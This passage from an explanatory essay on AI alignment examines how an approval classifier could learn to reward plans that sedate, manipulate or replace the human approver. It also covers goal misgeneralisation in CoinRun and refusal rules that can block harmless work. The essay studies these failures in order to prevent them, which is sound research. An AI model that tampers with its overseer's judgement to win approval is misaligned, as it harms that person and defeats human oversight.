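Developers could also forbid the role-holder rule and see what the network learns instead, but Arbital describes how this could go wrong. A system barred from modelling the person pressing the button could learn very complicated properties of the object on the pedestal, and these could amount to a hidden model of what fools her. An approval classifier might likewise learn many wordings and timings that tend to produce a yes, without any feature that a developer would recognise as "her later answer".

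The same page suggests countermeasures, such as limiting how complex the strawberry concept may become once the system has learned it well enough. It also proposes a toy experiment in which a simulated labeller makes regular mistakes and the learner gains new ways of pressing the button only at test time. Researchers who train diverse hypotheses could run it with two or more heads, and it would resemble the approval case more closely than the bird and portrait datasets do.

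### Whether anyone notices the right split

Suppose all this has gone well, but the pool also contains twenty irrelevant differences between plans, such as language, length or department. Each sets 200 plans apart from the rest, just as altering the approver does. If a pair of ACE heads learned one of the 21 differences at random, it would learn the right one about 5% of the time.

Training sixty independent pairs would raise the chance that at least one picked the right difference to about 95%. But the pairs would also pick nearly all the irrelevant differences, and together they could flag close to 4,000 ordinary plans.

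The approver would not have to read all of these. Disagreements between one pair of heads often have a common cause, so she could look at three examples from each pair and dismiss the groups where the cause is language or length. At five minutes per example, sixty pairs would take her 15 hours. The company could then add her labels for the dismissed groups to the source data and train again, so that new heads have less freedom to disagree about those differences. If each round of labels fully removed one irrelevant difference, only the relevant one would remain after at most twenty rounds.

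The weak assumption is that each pair picks a difference at random. Because of simplicity bias, sixty pairs may keep finding the same few easy differences, and a real pool probably has far more than twenty irrelevant ones. Repeated labelling would still make progress, since it removes the easy differences first. But nobody knows how many rounds it would take for the heads to disagree about the approver, and the company couldn't tell if it had stopped too early.

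### Could a capable model simply work out what was meant?

All four conditions concern classifiers that know little beyond their training data. Comments under the Arbital page on ambiguous inductions raise the possibility that a more capable system would not need such methods. Christiano wrote there that his first instinct was to build systems that respect people's preferences about how those systems compute, including when to ask for clarification. He treated ambiguity as a question of motivation rather than ability to learn.

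A commenter on Arbital closed the exchange by agreeing with the reply that "user" is itself a concept the system has to learn. The commenter added that easier inferences can guide harder ones, but that designers have to think hard about how this bootstrapping works and how confident they are in the lowest levels.

Another comment on Arbital argues more strongly for leaving such matters to the learner. The commenter accepts that techniques for identifying ambiguity could help avoid mistakes, but thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how much designers could delegate to the learning algorithm if they had a good enough way of evaluating results.

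In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky recounts an earlier, similar dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI system trained to produce human smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions that such faces would not fool.

Progress since then has supported Christiano and Hibbard on ability, since a current language model can presumably predict that the approver would object to the coffee plan. But a planner also needs to use that prediction when it chooses a plan. If the classifier that scores plans follows the role-holder rule, understanding people better helps it predict that the approver will later say yes, so it will score the sedative higher than a weaker classifier would.

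The company could instead ask a language model directly whether the approver, as she is now and with full information, would endorse the plan. The model learned what those words mean from other text, which provides much of the information that the log cannot. This may well be the best first step for the sedative and rewiring cases.

Replacing the approver brings back the difficulty about learned concepts. "The approver" can mean the person who holds the role today or whoever holds it at the time, and ordinary business writing uses the phrase both ways. A model that uses the second meaning will base its answer on the predicted views of the successor, who endorses everything. If the company names the person in its question instead, it will get the wrong answer when she retires and a legitimate successor takes over. Diverse heads could help expose this ambiguity, provided the pool contains both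 hostile replacements and ordinary retirements.

### Persuasion and education

Almost everyone would agree on the intended label for the sedative, even though the log doesn't contain it. A persuasive memo or a training course may have no settled label. People have proposed tests of whether an influence on someone is acceptable that draw the line in different places.

| Influence on the approver | Would she agree to it beforehand? | Does it work only if deletion is a good idea? | Can she easily shake off the effect? |
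|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced report | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Six-month course on the cost of storing data | Yes | Partly | No |
| One-sided report | No | No | Yes |
| A month of flattery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sedative | No | No | Yes, once it wears off |
| Brain alteration | No | No | No |

A test based on prior consent would allow the flattery, while a test based on whether the influence depends on the merits of the case would rule it out. A test based on reversibility would allow the sedative and forbid the course, which is plainly wrong for most purposes. Reversibility does seem to matter, though, when comparing the sedative with the brain alteration. Someone could combine the tests but would have to decide how to weight them, and the approval log contains no evidence on that.

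The approver's opinion afterwards doesn't settle whether the change was legitimate, because a student may end up grateful to either a good teacher or a successful indoctrinator. People condemn indoctrination, yet they often look back on decades of change in their own views as growing wiser.

Reflection beforehand is a better guide, but it may not give a single answer either. If the approver's conclusion depends on the order in which she hears the arguments, two equally honest periods of reflection could lead her to opposite verdicts on the same memo. Her concept of acceptable influence may not yet cover such a memo. Similarly, a child who learns to be "well-behaved" later discovers that obeying the rules and doing good can conflict, and has to work out which to care about more. Studying the child's earlier behaviour more closely would not reveal the answer.

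The contested cases also change the pool calculation. Suppose only 40 of the 200 plans involve drugging, rewiring or hostile replacement, and the other 160 are memos, courses and compliments. If the approver accepts all 160, the true mix rate is 0.4%, and even with a 1% bound ACE must find at least 60 of its 100 disagreements elsewhere. If she objects to every attempt to influence her, the rate could be far above 2%, because most business proposals are written to persuade.

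A test of diverse classifiers would need to score the clear and the contested plans separately. For the sedative, researchers could fix the label in advance and count misses. For the memos, they could ask forty reviewers and compare the disagreements among the heads with those among the reviewers. Disagreement among the heads would count as a success on a memo that divided the reviewers evenly and as a false alarm on the balanced report.

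## What to do with a flagged plan: asking, refusing, or satisfying every reading

If two classifiers disagree about the coffee plan before anyone carries it out, the company can ask the approver what she meant, refuse the plan, or look for another plan that does well under every reading of "approved". Researchers have tried some of these responses in CoinRun, a simple platform game with an ambiguous objective.

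### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

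Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal. The rewards also fit a third goal, reaching a tall wall, and the researchers needed further experiments to conclude that "go right" was the better explanation.

A few examples that separate the goals can help a lot. Agents went for the coin far more often when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The equivalent for the approval log would be a few correctly labelled plans that alter the approver.

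Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, claimed in 2023 to have solved the task without any rewards from the new levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins and record what it saw. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each and chose the one for getting the coin. The agent practised on the new levels for 100,000 time steps with that function as its reward, and the researchers tested it on 50,000 levels.

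| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over moving right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The ACE agent seems to pursue the coin. In one level, it jumps over the coin and then goes back for it, while the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall. But the ACE agent misses the coin in 28% of levels, so "solved" is too strong. Armstrong and colleagues did not test an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to tell how many of these misses come from a wrong goal and how many from poor play. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also practised on the new kind of level, which may account for some of the gain.

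The company measured the result itself, using an algorithm that was proprietary at the time. According to a footnote, one of the researchers behind the original CoinRun experiment considered the scoring method reasonable, but that does not verify the result. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported the claim but noted that it still had to hold up in real-world testing. Neither the paper nor the article mentions an independent replication.

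### Training on situations that separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tried to focus training on situations where the goals conflict. They used regret, the difference between the best reward an agent could expect in a level and the reward it earns.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching some cheese, and the cheese lies in the corner of 99 mazes out of 100. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0.99 on average, so ordinary training does little to change its behaviour. Its regret is 0 in those 99 mazes but 1 in the other. A program that searches for mazes with high regret will keep choosing that one until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

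Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent that nearly minimises its worst-case regret must also do nearly as well as possible at the true goal in new levels. But an agent that nearly maximises its average reward can still pursue the wrong goal if levels where the goals call for different behaviour are rare enough.

The experiments used three mouse-maze games, not CoinRun. In the game with cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed the goals to be distinguishable in about 10% of levels, while 1% was enough for every regret-based method. The results were less consistent in a game with keys and chests, where ordinary training did better than one of the regret-based methods. That method had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts and often got it wrong.

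The approach assumes that developers can train the agent in situations that separate the goals, and that the reward there is correct. If a planner is rewarded when the approver later says yes, drugging her earns the full reward and leaves no regret. An honest planner that she turns down would have high regret if drugging her could have made her say yes, so this kind of training would push it towards drugging her. A simulation could supply the correct reward, but somebody would first have to decide that drugging her counts as failure.

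### Putting the question to the approver

The question in CoinRun was easy to ask because a person could see the difference between the two pictures. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, was cautiously optimistic about generating several hypotheses and detecting when they conflict, but was much less sure what a future general AI system should do next. The conflict might be between two abstract concepts in the system's model of the world that nobody can interpret. A developer can show someone the photographs on which two image classifiers disagree, but there is no obvious way to show them a conflict between concepts like these.

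The system could use its own intelligence to word the question. To make it do this well, its designers would have to motivate it to find out what the person really wants in the ambiguous case. Byrnes argued that asking would then no longer be a safety feature for that part of the system's motivation. A flaw in that motivation can also lead the system to ask the wrong questions.

Classifiers that read plan descriptions avoid some of this difficulty, because the company can show the approver the plan itself. But the wording could still determine her answer. "Put a sedative in the approver's coffee" and "reduce the approver's stress before the budget review" could describe the same plan, so the planner should not write the questions.

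It can also be hard to get a system to ask in time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking consistently improved the agent's performance, but when the decision to ask was based on its internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. An approval classifier that has never needed to represent the approver's state of mind might likewise give no warning until after she has drunk the coffee.

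### Answers from an altered approver

Asking a question late can do more harm than not asking. Suppose a learner gives the endorsement rule and the role-holder rule equal odds, and allows a 1% chance that any recorded answer is a slip. If it asks about the coffee plan in advance and the approver says no, the odds become 99 to 1 for the endorsement rule. If it asks after she has drunk the coffee, she says yes, and the odds become 99 to 1 for the role-holder rule. A KWIK learner, which makes no allowance for slips, would then eliminate the endorsement rule.

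The learner's arithmetic is right in both cases, but it wrongly treats her later yes as evidence of what she meant by "approved", even though the drug would have made her say yes whatever she meant.

More ordinary verdicts cannot undo the damage, because both rules predict the same ones. Another question on which the rules differ could undo it if the drug has worn off. If the change is permanent, each such question adds to the damage, and after four the odds against the endorsement rule are about 96 million to one.

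The designer could let the learner consider that something may have tampered with the answer. If the learner assigns a 50% chance that a drug determined the yes, the odds move only to about 2 to 1 in favour of the role-holder rule. But the learner then needs some idea of what counts as tampering with the approver, which is a large part of what the company wanted to learn from her.

Asking before acting solves the most direct version of the problem, because a plan that hasn't started can't have drugged the person judging it. But earlier plans could still affect the approver's answer. Suppose she accepts plans with up to a 5% chance of losing data, and each briefing she approves raises the risk she will tolerate by a tenth. After 24 briefings she accepts up to a 49% chance, even though the system asked her before each one.

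The company could compare her current answers with those she gave at the start of the year. A large change might be due to the briefings' influence, but she might also have learned something. If the company always followed her original views, it would disregard everything she has learned since.

A free answer may also have no precise definition. Stuart Armstrong, who led the CoinRun work at Aligned AI, gives the example of an AI system that tells someone to act at once or their child will die. This puts enormous pressure on the person, yet most people would want the warning if it were true and there was no time to explain. They would not want it if the system had created the danger or could have stepped in sooner but didn't.

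### Refusing when any plausible theory predicts harm

A company that cannot rely on answers could refuse doubtful plans instead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out when this gives a guarantee. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, equally compatible with the evidence, and nobody knows which member is right. If the committee uses its most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk, it can never underestimate the risk.

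In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues consult only those above a cut-off. They rank the theories by posterior probability, meaning how likely each one is given the data so far. A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. For a proposed action x, they then prove that

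P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ max over theories i in the set of P(harm | x, theory i).

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the bound holds for every action at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Like the KWIK guarantee, this bound covers plans unlike any in the log, but only if the true theory is among those the system considers.

Here is how the rule might work for two new plans. The plausibilities in the table are the system's probabilities for each theory, and the last two columns give the chance of harm under each theory.

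| What counts as harm | Plausibility | Coffee plan | New printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever holds the approver's role objects afterwards | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| The company loses money | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| The present approver would object if well informed | 8% | 95% | 1% |
| Anything unfamiliar happens | 2% | 99% | 99% |

Suppose the company refuses any plan with a predicted risk above 20%. Averaging over the theories gives the coffee plan a risk of about 12%, so it passes. With α at 5%, the set includes the first three theories, and the system refuses the coffee plan and allows the printer, as the company would want. With α at 10%, the set excludes the third theory, so the coffee plan passes. With α at 1%, the set also includes the fourth theory, so the system refuses both plans.

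The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for the setting that works best here. If the third theory is true and started with a plausibility of 8%, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.4%, and at that setting the system must refuse the printer. With α at 5%, the theorem guarantees the bound with a probability of less than 38%.

Bengio and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a small experiment. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a very low α, the safeguard rejected almost all actions, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward, while with a high α it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like a safeguard that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives no clear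 practical reason to prefer the bound to an average.

Small risks also add up. One safeguard in the experiment knew the true theory, but the agent still died often when the safeguard allowed a 10% risk per action. If every action in a 25-step episode carries that risk, the chance of an explosion is about 93%. A company that considers 10,000 plans a year and allows a 0.1% risk for each could expect up to ten harmful ones.

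The paper also covers a pair of theories very similar to the endorsement and role-holder rules. In one, the data show whether harm has occurred, and in the other, whether somebody has recorded harm. Both theories fit accurate records equally well. With a low enough α, both are likely to remain in the set, so the system can refuse the first plan that would corrupt the records. This works only if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

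Stopping that first plan is essential. Suppose somebody carries out the coffee plan, the drugged approver raises no objection, and the system records "no harm". In the example above, the plausibility of the theory about her present judgement then falls from 8% to about 0.5%. With α at 1%, that theory drops out of the set, and the system would allow the next drugging.

Frequent refusals block useful plans and give employees a reason to raise the threshold or switch the system off. Doing nothing is also sometimes the harmful choice. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. For approvals, that would mean asking a person again, but about harmless plans, which she can label with little risk that anyone has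 tampered with her judgement.

### Looking for a plan that satisfies every reading

Instead of choosing between the readings of an objective, a planner could look for plans that do reasonably well on all of them. Armstrong has suggested adding the logarithms of the scores. With two readings, R₁ and R₂, the planner maximises

R = log R₁ + log R₂.

Suppose R₁ measures the approver's present endorsement of a plan and R₂ measures how likely the plan is to get a yes later:

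| Plan | R₁ | R₂ | Average | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on one reading | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.20 |
| Moderate on both | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.77 |
| Drug the approver's coffee | 0.001 | 10 | 5.0 | −4.61 |

An average would rank the coffee plan level with the better of the other two. The sum of logarithms ranks it far behind, because the sum falls without limit as either score approaches zero. Even certain approval later therefore can't make up for a complete lack of endorsement now.

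The "prudent" ACE agent in CoinRun maximised an average, so it does not test this formula. Pursuing both goals worked better than standard training, and asking worked better than either.

The mix protects the approver only if one reading gives a low score to drugging her. Suppose the heads have learned the role-holder rule and a rule about saving money. The coffee plan might score 10 on the first and 8 on the second. The natural logs of its scores would total 4.38, and it would beat both ordinary plans if their scores stayed the same.

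Each reading's scores also need a meaningful zero. Multiplying all of a reading's scores by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, so the readings can use different units. But adding 10 to every score in the table reverses the order of the first two plans, which then total 5.34 and 5.28. A neural network's raw outputs often have no natural zero, so the developer would have to decide which output counts as no endorsement.

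Duplicate readings can also distort the result. If three heads have learned the role-holder rule and one has learned the endorsement rule, the plan that is strong on one reading totals 6.59 and the moderate plan 5.55. If each head can only approve or reject, the mix requires unanimous approval and the number of heads per reading does not matter, because a single rejection contributes the logarithm of zero and rules the plan out.

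In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong called this kind of combination "more a placeholder than a full method". The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave an example in which it fails. Someone wants a high bank balance, and the evidence so far fits two readings. Either they always want it high, or they want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. After that point, the two readings are exact opposites, so no balance satisfies both.

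Armstrong accepted that the method does not really work for directly opposed values. He would ignore a reading that suddenly reverses unless something in the person's behaviour hints at the reversal. This seems sensible for bank balances, but a company that trained its classifiers with D-BAT could face opposed readings constantly, because D-BAT rewards the classifiers for giving opposite answers to every plan in the pool. If they did disagree on every plan, a planner that needed both to approve could propose nothing from the pool.

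### Armstrong's programme on value generalisation

In 2026, Armstrong proposed a research programme on what he calls value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI system have encountered before. It has three stages:

1. The system recognises when a situation is unlike those that shaped its values, and stops.
2. It works out which values and concepts matter in the new situation, so that it can ask a person a useful question.
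3. It extends the values itself, with less and less human help.

For the first stage, Armstrong distinguishes situations that are merely new, which occur all the time, from those that are new in ways that could affect what people value. A method that could reliably use this distinction to separate plans in Portuguese from the coffee plan would be a real advance on D-BAT and ACE.

To show why the second stage matters, Armstrong adapted the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken in reply. He told Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, about a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow" whom someone had grabbed by the neck, and asked whether it was human. The model defended the fellow's humanity and even mentioned Diogenes, but it did not consider that the fellow might be a chicken. This is one deliberately misleading prompt,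 so it is weak evidence about language models in general, but it illustrates how a description can hide the detail that matters, as "reduce the approver's stress" would.

Armstrong also argues that the approver's present views may not settle every case, because people do not yet have criteria for what would count as pressure or trickery in some future circumstances. A system that follows their current values perfectly could therefore lead them into those circumstances without breaking any rule they now hold. The endorsement rule has this weakness because it relies on the approver's present standards, which do not cover those circumstances.

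No one can yet assess how well the programme works. Armstrong says it builds on results including progress on goal misgeneralisation that, to his knowledge, no other approach has achieved, but he has not published the methods behind his more recent work and has yet to set benchmarks for each stage. He favours a company over an academic project, partly because he thinks open publication would be dangerous, since the research could also make AI systems more capable. That may justify secrecy, but secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the claims, much as it did with CoinRun in 2023.

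One reader of the proposal asked what the research would involve in practice and suggested training a model on good examples of people reasoning about unfamiliar moral problems. Armstrong replied that such examples could help but were not the plan, and he declined to give all the details. He thinks people notice unfamiliar situations largely without conscious reasoning, so written arguments would not capture the skill.

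Another commenter doubted that the ability is missing. Language models learn from so much human writing, the commenter argued, that their values may already generalise about as widely as human values do, unless later training spoils them. Armstrong replied that a system can correctly predict what people would want without acting on it, and that designers need an explicit method to build generalised values into its goals. The objection still has some force for a classifier, which only has to recognise a bad plan.

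The commenter also objected that anybody present would have seen the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. Armstrong agreed that a trained scene describer could solve that case, but he expects such a system to fail elsewhere, though he could not say where. The commenter then asked how anyone would verify that a system's actions meet its moral goals. Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalisation, which he has not yet published, would let researchers test, and to some extent prove, that a system generalises values at least as well as a person would.
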